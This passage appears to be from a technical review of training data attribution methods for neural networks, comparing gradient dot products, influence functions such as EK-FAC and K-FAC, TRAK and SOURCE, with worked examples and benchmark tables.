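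Wei and colleagues set the damping to 0.01 because it agreed better with further training than 0.001, the value in earlier work. Agreement rose as they increased the damping, and they say that more tuning might have improved the results. Since an influence function with very large damping gives the same ranking as the dot product, a method that inverts the matrix accurately should at least match the dot product's peak when the damping is tuned. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA therefore scored lower partly because the damping was suited to long training, and partly because their curvature estimates are limited. Wei and colleagues suggest adjusting the damping to move between the two kinds of method, but they didn't test this.

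TRAK's projection step uses no damping, which by the same rule corresponds to endless training. Wei and colleagues mention two other reasons for its poor result. They ran it without its ensemble, which improves it greatly, and Park and colleagues had originally tested it against retraining from scratch rather than further training.

### Why DataInf behaves like a dot product

The similarity between DataInf's scores and those of the dot product was typically above 0.95, although DataInf is supposed to be an influence function. The reason lies in how it avoids inverting a large matrix. The Gauss-Newton matrix it starts from is an average of $g_i g_i^{\top}$ over the training gradients $g_i$, and DataInf replaces the inverse of this average with the average of the inverses. Each of those has a simple formula. For one layer of the network with damping $\lambda$, the score is

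$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(g_q\cdot g_z \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(g_q\cdot g_i)(g_i\cdot g_z)}{\lambda+\lVert g_i\rVert^2}\right)$$

and DataInf adds up the scores of the layers. The first term is the dot product. Wei and colleagues infer from the high similarity that the second term, the correction for curvature, is small.

The formula limits the correction. It subtracts a matrix from the identity, and that matrix's eigenvalues add up to less than 1 because each of the $n$ training examples contributes less than $1/n$. In any one layer, the correction can therefore reduce the weight of at most one direction by more than half, while an accurate inverse can do this to thousands.

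Suppose every training gradient has length 1, half of them point along one common direction, and the rest are spread evenly over 50 rare directions, with all 51 directions at right angles to each other. With a damping of 0.01, the exact inverse weights a rare direction 25.5 times as heavily as the common one, DataInf weights it about twice as heavily, and the dot product weights both equally. DataInf can still differ from the dot product if damping varies between layers, since that changes how much each layer counts.

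When DataInf and the dot product score alike in other comparisons, we learn little about whether curvature helps, because DataInf uses so little of it.

### Why the dot product usually beat the cosine

Long gradients were a problem in Hanawa and colleagues' tests, but gradient length is useful for predicting the effect of further training, because an example with a longer gradient moves the parameters further. The mislabelled truck from the earlier example is a bad explanation of why the model recognises a cat, but leaving it out of the next training step would change the query's loss almost three times as much as leaving out the genuine match.

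Wei and colleagues' derivation of the first step gives the dot product, not the cosine, which also divides by the gradients' lengths. On one of the two regression datasets, the curves for the dot product and the cosine coincided, as they would if all the gradients were about equally long.

For almost every query in the sentiment data, the same two of the 50 training texts had the largest effect on BERT. They were the negative "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and the positive "a fresh infusion". A method that looks for the best match to each query would have trouble finding them. Wei and colleagues suggest that the two texts matter for sentiment in general. They also note that the negative one is hard to classify because "hits" is normally a positive word.

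### Low agreement on images and text

On CIFAR-10 and SST-2, every method agreed much less with further training than on the tabular data. Wei and colleagues concede that the methods might not resemble further training at all on these two datasets, so the dot product's lead there is weak evidence in its favor.

The reference scores have unusual distributions on CIFAR-10 and SST-2. On FICO and Folktables, about as many examples help as hurt. On CIFAR-10, a few examples help a lot and hardly any hurt much, and this pattern is stronger after 11 steps than after one. The gradient cosine's scores match that distribution more closely than the dot product's do. On SST-2, nearly all the scores are close to zero, with one or two exceptions at each end, so missing one of those exceptions can greatly reduce a method's agreement with the reference scores. Wei and colleagues have no full explanation for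 the low agreement.

Noise in the reference accounts for some of the disagreement. Averaging the reference over more random orders raised agreement, especially for the first-order methods, though 10 or 20 orders gave most of the gain. A single reference run could therefore understate the dot product's early advantage.

The computation needed for the reference also limited the number of examples. Each further training run of BERT took about 12 minutes, and testing 50 examples with 100 orders each required 5,000 runs, or about 1,000 GPU-hours. The 50 images from CIFAR-10 are a random 0.1% of its training set, and most of them probably have little to do with any given query. Good agreement on such a sample doesn't guarantee that a method would find the most influential images among all 50,000. The experiment also didn't leave out groups of examples, whose joint effect can differ from the sum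 of their separate effects.

To check that the reference measures something useful, Wei and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in the examples they left out, and used one epoch of further training to detect the flipped labels. The ROC AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, was 0.995 on SST-2 and 0.758 on FICO, but only 0.627 on Folktables.

The choice of reference can also favour one kind of method. In 2022, another group proposed the proximal Bregman response function as a reference, with a training objective that penalises moving away from the finished model. Influence functions approximate it well, and Wei and colleagues point out that its objective was designed to be close to them. Their own reference is closer to ordinary training, but it starts with a single gradient step, whose effect the gradient dot product predicts almost by definition.

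These results don't carry over to training from scratch. On Concrete and Energy, Wei and colleagues also retrained leaving out one example at a time, and every gradient method's scores were nearly uncorrelated with the change in loss. This fits the general distrust of leave-one-out retraining for neural networks.

### What a user of downloaded weights can do

Every method in the comparison needs the gradients of the training examples, so it requires the training data as well as the final weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download, from fully open models, which also come with their data and code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families that release data, training code and checkpoints. With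 those checkpoints, a user can also apply TracIn or SOURCE. Wei and colleagues' setting fits best where someone has published a finished model and named the public dataset it was trained on, but kept no checkpoints.

A user who plans a short fine-tuning run on a finished model can use the dot product of gradients to estimate which examples will matter most for a query. It takes far less computation than an influence function and was at least as accurate over short runs, although it may not be accurate enough to rely on for image and text models. Over a longer run the scores go out of date, so they are worth recomputing from the partly trained model. The user can also check a few scores by running the further training itself with 10 or 20 random orders of the training data. Wei and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by training only a small set of added parameters.

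A user without the original training data can still score new examples. Wei and colleagues see no obstacle to measuring the effect of further training on examples the model has never seen, which would make the method useful for selecting data, but they leave this to future work.

Schioppa and colleagues used influence scores to correct a model's wrong predictions on language and image tasks. For each wrong prediction, they identified the influential training examples and took a few gradient steps on them. This avoids retraining and stays within the short range where the scores are most accurate.

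Gradient similarity scores are much weaker evidence about a model's past training than about the effect of further training. If a document's gradient has a high dot product with an answer's gradient, a further step on that document would probably make the answer more likely, but the model may have learned the answer elsewhere. Conversely, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples with the most influence on a model so far need not be the best ones to train it on next. The final model alone therefore can't reliably show whether a copyrighted book or a poisoned file caused a particular behaviour.

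## Predicting the result of retraining on part of the data

Gradient similarity is usually worse than Hessian-based influence functions at predicting the results of retraining models from scratch on random parts of the training data. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) measures how well a method's predictions match those results. In most published comparisons, methods that use a curvature matrix score highest. Averaging over several trained models raises their scores further but barely raises the score of the gradient dot product.

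The dot product can predict retraining results poorly when many small scores add more variation than a few large ones. Suppose a language model learns from 1,000 documents of ordinary English and two that give the boiling point of ethanol, and researchers retrain it on random halves of this data. Any half contains about 500 ordinary documents, so the retrained models all write about equally good English, but whether they answer 78 °C depends on how many of the two ethanol documents the half kept. Let the dot product with the query be 1 for each ethanol document, 0.1 for half of the ordinary documents and −0.1 for the other half. The squared scores add up to 10 for the ordinary documents and 2 for the ethanol documents, so the ordinary documents cause most of the variation in a subset's total, and the predictions correlate with the answers at only about 0.4 (the square root of 2/12). If the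 loss curves 100 times as steeply along the directions that ordinary documents share, the influence function makes their scores 100 times smaller relative to the ethanol documents' scores, and the correlation is almost 1.

### How TRAK works

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, is an influence function computed on compressed gradients. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their final values, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression. The input features of this regression are the gradients of the margin, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Since 1981, statisticians have had a good formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.

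Each gradient has millions of entries, so TRAK multiplies all of them by the same random matrix. This compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers and roughly preserves the dot products between them. If $\phi_z$ is the compressed margin gradient of a training example, $\phi_q$ that of the query, and $\Phi$ the matrix with one row for each training example, the score from one model is

$$\phi_q^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_z\,(1-p_z)$$

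Multiplying the training example's margin gradient by $1-p_z$ gives its loss gradient, up to sign, so without the inverse matrix the formula is a gradient dot product. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ is close to the Gauss-Newton matrix, which would also weight each example by $p(1-p)$. Park and colleagues left these weights out because including them lowered the LDS.

TRAK then averages over models trained on different random halves of the data. For tasks with many classes, it also shrinks every score towards zero, and the small ones become exactly zero.

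### TRAK against TracIn and influence functions

For each task, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained five models on each. They averaged the LDS over 2,000 queries. The number in brackets is how many trained models a method used to compute its scores.

| Task and model | TracIn | Influence function | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10), ResNet-9 | 0.056 (100) | not reported | 0.203 (5) |
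| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.271 (20) |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?), BERT | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.416 (10) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.188 (100) |

TracIn and the influence function perform similarly on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, where their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The influence function scores higher on ImageNet, but it used 20 models and TracIn used one, and both scores are close to zero. Park and colleagues also tried a version of TracIn that uses the gradient cosine, and it did no better than the dot-product version.

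Both baselines were weaker than they could have been. The influence function used LiSSA on the last layer only, because LiSSA diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to the last layer, averaging over 100 models, its LDS fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2, from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. Ignoring the other layers therefore probably explains much of the influence function's poor performance. TracIn used gradients compressed to between 500 and 1,000 numbers. Compression to that size typically changes the cosine between two gradients by 0.03 to 0.045, which is enough to hide a weak similarity.

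Park and colleagues also compared the methods' scores with those of datamodels, which fit a score for each training example directly to the outputs of retrained models. They trained up to 300,000 models to fit the CIFAR-10 datamodels. Among training examples with nonzero datamodel scores, the rank correlation was 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models, 0.03 for both the influence function and the cosine version of TracIn, and 0.00 for TracIn.

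A removal test gave a similar result for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, the researchers deleted the 400 training examples that each method scored highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. Deleting the examples TRAK scored highest lowered the normalised similarity between the image and its caption by 0.36. Deleting the pair's nearest neighbours according to CLIP lowered it by 0.11, and deleting the examples TracIn scored highest had no significant effect.

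### How much comes from the matrix and how much from averaging

Removing the inverse matrix from TRAK, with everything else unchanged, cut its LDS on CIFAR-2 from 0.499 to 0.056. This is the paper's cleanest comparison between a curvature matrix and the identity. Both versions average scores across models, but Park and colleagues don't give the number of models for this table.

On CIFAR-2, TRAK scored 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. TracIn, which uses a plain dot product, scored 0.056 even with 100 models. Using TRAK's matrix without averaging over models added about 0.04 to the dot product's score, and averaging without the matrix left that score near 0.056, so most of TRAK's gain depends on having both.

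A plausible reason is that the inverse Hessian magnifies the flat directions, where estimates differ a lot between training runs, so averaging over runs cancels the resulting errors. The dot product gives too much weight to the steep directions, which similar examples share in every run, so its errors repeat and averaging doesn't remove them.

TRAK averages the scores of the separate models, which gave an LDS of 0.499 on CIFAR-2. When Park and colleagues instead averaged the models' tables of gradient dot products and then computed one set of scores, the LDS was 0.120.

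Training 100 models is practical for a ResNet-9 but not for a large language model, so they looked for substitutes. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for the final models of 100 separate runs. Stopping early saved less training. With gradients compressed to 1,000 numbers, averages over 100 models scored 0.204 after five epochs and 0.308 after 25.

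Larger compressed gradients preserve the dot products better, but beyond a certain size the LDS fell. Park and colleagues suggest that stronger compression also acts as regularisation, with a role similar to damping. The best size increased with the number of models averaged.

### How SOURCE divides training into segments

The influence function and single-model TRAK use only the finished model. SOURCE, Bae and colleagues' method, divides training into several segments and applies the formula for a limited number of training steps to each one. Their experiments mostly used six checkpoints and three segments, for early, middle and late training.

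For each segment, SOURCE averages the step size $\eta$, the Hessian $H$ (approximated with EK-FAC) and the training example's gradient $g$ over the segment's checkpoints. If the segment has $K$ steps, the example shifts the parameters along a direction with curvature $h$ by its average gradient in that direction times $(1-e^{-\eta K h})/h$, up to a constant and the sign. Each later segment multiplies this shift by $e^{-\eta K h}$, using its own $\eta$, $K$ and $h$, which removes most of the shift along high-curvature directions and keeps most of it along low-curvature ones. SOURCE adds up what remains of the shifts from all segments and takes the dot product with the query's gradient.

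Suppose training has two segments with $\eta K = 1$ in each, and the curvature is 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another. A training example has gradient (2, 0.2) in the first segment and zero in the second, because the model has learned the example by then. The query's gradient is (1, 1).

| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the first segment, per unit of gradient | 0.245 | 0.885 |
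| Fraction that survives the second segment | 0.018 | 0.779 |
| The example's gradient in the first segment | 2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the score | 0.009 | 0.138 |

SOURCE gives the example a score of 0.147, almost all of it from the flat direction. TracIn, with one checkpoint per segment, gives it 2.2, almost all from the steep direction. An influence function computed at the final model gives it zero.

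Splitting the run into segments matters only because the gradient and the Hessian change during training.

### LDS on FashionMNIST

Bae and colleagues trained a three-layer network for 20 epochs on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing. For the reference values, they retrained the network on 100 random halves of that data with ten random seeds each, 1,000 models in all. The table gives the LDS when each method uses one trained model and when it averages over ten.

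| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the last hidden layer | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The 95% intervals are at most 0.03 on either side, so only the smallest gaps are in doubt.

With a single model each, TracIn with full gradients beats TRAK, so a compressed matrix from one run can evidently be worse than no matrix. The influence function with EK-FAC covers all the layers and leads TracIn by 0.10 with one model and by 0.24 with ten. As in Park and colleagues' experiments, averaging over models helped the dot product little. Averaging over ten models added only 0.01 to TracIn's dot product, compared with 0.15 to the influence function and 0.18 to TRAK.

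Hydra helps separate the effect of curvature from that of following the training run. Like unrolling, it adds up an example's gradients over every step at which the example appeared, but it sets the Hessian to zero. It scored 0.16 on one model, slightly worse than TracIn, which used only six checkpoints, so the extra detail about the training run didn't make up for the missing curvature.

SOURCE with one training run scored 0.46, about the same as the influence function averaged over ten runs, which scored 0.45. SOURCE takes about six times the computation of one EK-FAC influence function, because it needs the gradients and the EK-FAC matrices at all six checkpoints. Averaging the parameters within each segment before computing these halves the computation.

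Direct estimates from retrained models did worse than any of these curvature methods. Bae and colleagues trained 512 models on random halves of the training data, then scored each example by the difference in average output between the models trained on it and the rest. These scores had an LDS of 0.11.

SOURCE's lead over the influence function may be partly due to damping. Bae and colleagues used a damping of 0.00000001 for the influence function, to match TRAK, which uses none. Their own rule, which sets the damping from the length of training, gives roughly 0.002 for this network, about 200,000 times as much. This figure accounts for momentum, which makes each step about ten times as large. They don't report results for an influence function with that damping. SOURCE with a single segment would be similar to that influence function, and they find that one segment can work well but several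 usually work better.

### Other tasks, and how many models the reference needs

Bae and colleagues ran the same test on small regression networks, MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, BERT fine-tuned on three text tasks, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With one trained model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. With ten, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10. It still did better than the other methods on CIFAR-10 when the top-scoring images were deleted and the model was retrained.

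The quality of the reference varied between tasks. Each task used 100 random halves of the training data, with 100 models trained per subset for the regression networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and five for BERT and GPT-2. Training more models per subset raised the scores of TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE in particular. Comparisons with few models per subset, including those of Park and colleagues, may therefore understate the advantage of using curvature.

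Subset size usually had little effect on how the methods ranked. Removing just one example sharply lowered every method's LDS, which is the usual problem with leave-one-out retraining. But for linear models solved exactly, the influence function did best when only one example was missing, because there was no random variation and its approximation works better for small changes.

### Short training favours the dot product

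TracIn beat the influence function when training was short. Bae and colleagues replaced 30% of the targets in a concrete-strength dataset with random values, relabelled 30% of their FashionMNIST images, and trained networks on each dataset for only three epochs. TracIn did better than the influence function on both datasets, and SOURCE did better than TracIn. On the original versions, after 20 epochs of training, the influence function had done better than TracIn.

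This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that the dot product best predicts the early part of further training. But the damping was again 0.00000001, whereas the rule would give about 0.04 for the FashionMNIST network. With the larger value, the influence function would have been closer to the dot product and might have predicted as well.

The same weakness appeared in linear models, so it doesn't come from the complexity of deep networks. Bae and colleagues trained a linear regression and a logistic regression for three epochs, and SOURCE did better than the influence function at every subset size. The gap narrowed when they trained the models for longer.

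Influence functions also work poorly when training has several stages. In one experiment, Bae and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how the first stage affected the final model's results on the 30-degree digits. Influence functions can't separate the stages, so they were applied to the pooled data. SOURCE used one segment for each stage and did better.

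Their derivation also covers Adam and similar optimisers, which rescale the gradient by a matrix $P$ before each step. With one segment, the score becomes approximately

$$g_q^{\top}(H+\lambda P^{-1})^{-1}g_z$$

where $\lambda$ is again the damping from their rule. For a short run, $\lambda$ is large and the score approaches $g_q^{\top}P\,g_z$ divided by $\lambda$. For a model trained briefly with Adam, the natural first-order score therefore includes the optimiser's rescaling, which the plain dot product leaves out.

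### Improving the EK-FAC inverse

EK-FAC's matrix is only an approximation, so a more accurate inverse might increase the influence function's lead. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces ASTRA, which combines EK-FAC with repeated corrections like those of LiSSA. With $v$ for the query's gradient, $G$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\widehat{G}$ for EK-FAC's damped approximation of it, an iteration of this kind is

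$$r_j = r_{j-1} + \alpha\,\widehat{G}^{-1}\left(v-(G+\lambda I)\,r_{j-1}\right)$$

The bracket is the remaining error, since it would be zero if $r_{j-1}$ were exact. LiSSA is the same iteration without $\widehat{G}^{-1}$. Each round still needs products with $G$ on batches of data, which must be recomputed for every query, while EK-FAC's matrices can be reused for all queries.

Suppose the true curvatures are 4 and 0.25, the approximate curvatures are 3 and 0.5, and $v$ is (1, 1), with $\alpha=1$ and no damping. The exact answer is (0.25, 4). The approximation alone gives (0.33, 2), so its second entry, along the flat direction, is half the exact value. One correction gives (0.22, 3), a second gives (0.26, 3.5) and a third gives (0.247, 3.75). LiSSA with a step size of 0.1 needs about 110 rounds to get as close along the flat direction as the third correction does.

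The paper applies the same refinement to SOURCE and concludes that better inverses lead to better attribution. If this holds widely, EK-FAC's score of 0.30 on FashionMNIST understates how well an accurate influence function could do, and the dot product is further behind than it appears in the table.

### Newer comparisons that include first-order methods

Several papers from 2025 keep the gradient dot product or cosine as a baseline. *Integrated Influence* (2025) trained linear regressions on synthetic data and computed the LDS at different levels of noise. When the noise was low, the influence function scored only slightly higher than TracIn. The theory predicts a near-tie if the input features are uncorrelated and have similar variances. The paper's own method did better than both, especially when the noise was high.

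*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) covers image generators and groups its gradient baselines by whether they use a kernel, the matrix between the two gradients. The dot product and the cosine don't use one. For language models, the benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) includes both, along with LESS, which adds a correction for the optimiser's rescaling to the cosine. LESS is close to the first-order score that Bae and colleagues' formula gives for Adam.

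A comparison can favour one method if only that method's scores are thresholded. TRAK shrinks small scores towards zero, which can raise the LDS when each prediction depends on only a few training examples, and Park and colleagues describe this thresholding only as a step in their own method. *Daunce* (2025) thresholds the scores of every method it compares, so its LDS figures don't have this problem.

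### The highest attainable score

An additive method can predict the retrained models almost perfectly when only a few examples are removed. *MAGIC* (2025) reports an LDS near 1.0 for leaving out a small part of the training data, such as 1%, in experiments where the other methods often stayed below 0.4. The method also predicted the actual test loss almost exactly, which a high LDS doesn't require.

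An LDS that high also depends on how the reference models are retrained. They must repeat the randomness of the original run, or the researchers must average it out, because otherwise differences between seeds could easily hide the effect of losing 1% of the data.

*MAGIC* also uses one score per example, so that restriction can't explain the other methods' low scores at 1%. Their errors must come from how they approximate training. This argument is weaker for larger removals. At 20%, the LDS of *MAGIC* also falls, because the model's output no longer changes in proportion to the weights of the missing examples. Park and colleagues and Bae and colleagues removed half of the data in their experiments, where the best possible score for an additive method is probably lower still. The 0.53 that SOURCE reached on FashionMNIST may therefore be closer to the best possible score than it looks.

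## Small networks in which the Hessian can be computed exactly

When an influence function predicts badly on a large network, the cause may be the approximate Hessian it has to use or the idea of correcting for curvature. Hong and colleagues separated the two by training networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They then replaced it with matrices that take less computation, introducing one approximation at a time, and measured how the LDS changed. A less accurate Hessian need not lower the LDS, because influence functions assume a model at the minimum of its loss and a tiny change to the data, and neither assumption holds when a partly trained network loses half of its training images.

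### The networks

Hong and colleagues used 1,797 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, with 1,617 for training and 179 as queries. They trained fully connected networks and chose a smooth activation function (tanh) so that the Hessian and the GGN would differ. In one set of runs, they trained a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units for 10, 100 or 1,000 epochs. In another, the depth was one, four or eight layers. In the last, a single hidden layer had 32, 64 or 128 units. The largest of these networks has about 9,600 parameters, so its Hessian has about 92 million entries.

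For each setting they trained 5,000 networks, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the training data. They trained ten times as many networks per half as Park and colleagues did.

### Four steps from the Hessian to K-FAC

The Hessian is the sum of the GGN and a remainder, the curvature of the network's outputs multiplied by its errors. Suppose a network has one parameter, $\theta = 1$, its output is $\theta^2$, and the loss is half the squared distance from a target $y$. The Hessian is $4 + 2(1-y)$, while the GGN is 4 for any target. They agree when $y = 1$, where the network makes no error. The Hessian is 1 when $y = 2.5$ and −2 when $y = 4$. Replacing the Hessian with the GGN therefore makes the most difference while the network still makes large errors, as it does early in training.

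The remainder does not in general vanish at a local minimum or in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, although Hong and colleagues write that it also vanishes in these cases. At a minimum, the examples' gradients average to zero, but each example can still have an error. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) points out that reaching a minimum does not by itself make the remainder small. In a ReLU network, weights in successive layers multiply each other, so the output still has nonzero second derivatives with respect to pairs of weights in different layers.

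The next matrix, the block-diagonal GGN, drops every entry that links parameters in different layers. For example, two parameters in different layers might each have curvature 1 and be linked by an entry of 0.9. The curvature is then 1.9 along the direction that raises both equally and 0.1 along the direction that raises one and lowers the other equally. The influence function weights each direction by the inverse of its curvature, which gives 0.53 and 10. Without the link, the matrix is the identity and the influence function becomes the gradient dot product.

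In theory, ignoring the links between layers does less damage when a model has many output classes. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that these links become negligible as the number of classes grows, for linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation. The digits have ten classes and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces, so the result for the digits may overstate the damage for language models.

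Within each layer's block, EK-FAC computes its directions from the layer's inputs and output gradients separately. If these directions differ from the block's true eigenvectors, EK-FAC ignores the off-diagonal curvature terms between them, with the same effect as in the two-weight example.

K-FAC estimates the curvature along each of these directions as the average squared input times the average squared gradient. Suppose a weight's input and output gradient are both 2 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest. Both average squares are 2, so K-FAC estimates a curvature of 4. EK-FAC measures the average of the squared product, which is 8. K-FAC's inverse therefore gives this weight twice the influence it should have.

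### Inverting the matrices and measuring their error

Damping would have changed some of the five matrices more than others, so Hong and colleagues left it out. They computed each matrix's eigenvalues, gave directions with eigenvalues of 0.0001 or less in absolute value a weight of zero, and weighted the others by one over the eigenvalue. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.00011 therefore gets a weight of about 9,100 and one with an eigenvalue of 0.00009 gets none, whereas damping would give both nearly the same weight. Under their formula, the exact Hessian's inverse also keeps negative eigenvalues larger than 0.0001 in absolute value.

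They measured the error of an approximate matrix $\hat H$ by multiplying a training gradient $v$ by its inverse and then by the true Hessian, which should return $v$:

$$\frac{\lVert H\hat H^{-1}v - v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The reported error, averaged over the training gradients, is sensitive to different mistakes than the LDS is. If the estimate of a curvature is twice the true value, the error is 0.25 whether the true curvature is 4 or 0.01. In the influence score, however, the direction's weight drops from 0.25 to 0.125 when the true curvature is 4, and from 100 to 50 when it is 0.01. Multiplying $\hat H^{-1}$ by a constant also changes the error but does not change the LDS.

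### Results as training gets longer

Hong and colleagues found that the exact Hessian had the highest LDS or tied with the GGN, followed by the block-diagonal GGN, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Matrices with lower error generally had higher LDS. The table shows the percentages *Better Hessians Matter* gives for each step's share of the total rise in error and the total fall in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC, for the eight-layer network.

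| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Error, 100 | Error, 1,000 | LDS loss, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 100 | LDS loss, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.04 | 71.6 | 19.4 | 5.2 |
| GGN to block-diagonal GGN | 6.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 13.1 | 26.3 | 47.0 |
| Block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC | 29.6 | 26.8 | 50.7 | −2.3 | 30.4 | 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 | 58.1 | 41.0 | 17.6 | 24.0 | 39.2 |

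Hong and colleagues describe the 71.6 as percentage points of LDS, but each column adds up to 100, so the figures must be shares of the total loss in LDS. The gap between the matrices' LDS values narrowed during training and was small after 1,000 epochs, so K-FAC's 39.2% at that stage is a share of a small difference.

At 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN accounted for only 3.5% of the error but 71.6% of the drop in LDS. This is probably because the two matrices differ mainly along flat or negatively curved directions, where the training gradients are small and mistakes barely affect the error measure, but where the inverse magnifies any overlap. The difference between the matrices shrinks as the network fits its data, which explains why the replacement hardly mattered by the end of training.

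At the same stage, going from the block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC added 29.6% of the error, yet the LDS rose slightly. So a more accurate matrix did not always give better predictions, although the rise is small enough to be noise. Hong and colleagues say that the uncertainty remains considerable for short training and for deep networks, and this network was deep and trained only briefly.

The exact Hessian's lead early in training is surprising because, in Wei and colleagues' experiments, LiSSA did consistently worse with the true Hessian than with the GGN. But LiSSA can diverge along directions of negative curvature, while Hong and colleagues inverted the eigenvalues directly. Wei and colleagues were also predicting something different, the result of further training a finished model. The GGN also failed in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, which computed exact Hessians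 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Influence scores from a damped GGN had an $R^2$ between −0.49 and −0.19 in three experiments, a worse fit than a constant.

### Depth and width

The next table gives the same shares of the LDS loss for networks of different shapes, all trained for 100 epochs.

| Step | 1 layer, 16 units | 4 layers, 16 units | 8 layers, 16 units | 1 layer, 32 units | 1 layer, 64 units | 1 layer, 128 units |
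|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 11.7 | 39.7 | 19.4 | 11.8 | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| GGN to block-diagonal GGN | 8.8 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 47.3 | 25.4 | 42.8 |
| Block-diagonal GGN to EK-FAC | 33.8 | 11.7 | 30.4 | 10.0 | 20.8 | 10.5 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 45.6 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 35.2 | 32.2 |

In the original, the LDS changes are positive for the three wider networks and negative for depth and training length. Positive changes would mean that each cruder matrix improved the LDS, but Hong and colleagues report the same ordering at every width, so the positive signs probably come from dividing one negative number by another.

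Deeper networks had a lower LDS and a higher error with every matrix. Hong and colleagues traced this to changes in the matrices. As depth increased, the remainder grew relative to the Hessian, the links between layers grew strongly relative to the rest of the GGN, and EK-FAC's directions overlapped less with the true eigenvectors of each block. The assumption of exact eigenvectors in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* is therefore less accurate for deeper networks.

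They conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues account for most of the error and most of the loss in LDS. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC caused more than half of the error in five of the eight settings, but it never caused more than 45.6% of the LDS loss. It was the largest single cause of LDS loss in only two settings. Dropping the links between layers was the largest cause in three, all with a single hidden layer or very long training.

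The shares also vary in ways that are hard to explain by the networks' shape. Hong and colleagues say that the links between layers matter more for deeper networks, and with 16 units that step's share does rise with depth, from 8.8% to 26.3%. But in networks with one hidden layer, it is 47.3% with 32 units, 25.4% with 64 and 42.8% with 128. Differences this large between similar networks suggest that the decomposition is noisy. The overall ordering is better supported than the share of any one step. It agrees with *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, which reports that EK-FAC gives better influence estimates than K-FAC and that refining EK-FAC's inverse improves them further.

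### No comparison with the gradient dot product

*Better Hessians Matter* compares five curvature matrices but does not include the identity, which would reduce the influence function to a gradient dot product. It shows that a poor estimate of the curvature usually predicts retraining worse than a good one, but it leaves open whether the dot product would have scored above or below K-FAC, which came last of the five. Testing the dot product would have required no further retraining, because the 5,000 networks for each setting already existed.

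The closest evidence comes from Bae and colleagues. Their influence function did better than TracIn after 20 epochs of training on FashionMNIST, but did worse than TracIn after three epochs on a partly relabelled version of the dataset.

The missing dot-product baseline would have been most useful at 10 epochs, when Hong and colleagues' method of inverting their matrices was least suited to the length of training. Their step size started at 0.03 and fell on a cosine schedule, so ten epochs amount to about 500 steps with an average size of roughly 0.015. Under Bae and colleagues' rule, the matching damping is about 0.13, which would cap the weight of any direction at about 8. Hong and colleagues' threshold of 0.0001 allows weights of up to 10,000. At 1,000 epochs the cap rises to about 760, so the mismatch is a hundred times smaller. All five influence functions may therefore have scored lower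 after short training than they would have with suitable damping, a problem the dot product would not have had.

### Digits and language models

Hong and colleagues warn that the ordering may not hold for larger models, and they tested no convolutional networks or transformers. They also did not vary the threshold, but they propose trying values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻², with and without damping, to find out how much of the difference between the matrices comes from the inversion.

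The small networks had shown a difference between EK-FAC and K-FAC, but a later experiment on transformers found almost none. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-type language model on 5.6 billion tokens (word pieces) and searched its training sentences for examples of grammatical constructions. For 16 pairs of queries per construction, the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. In a larger test, an average of 56.1% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC, at a damping of 0.1. Sindlinger and colleagues decided that EK-FAC's correction was not worth another pass over the training data.

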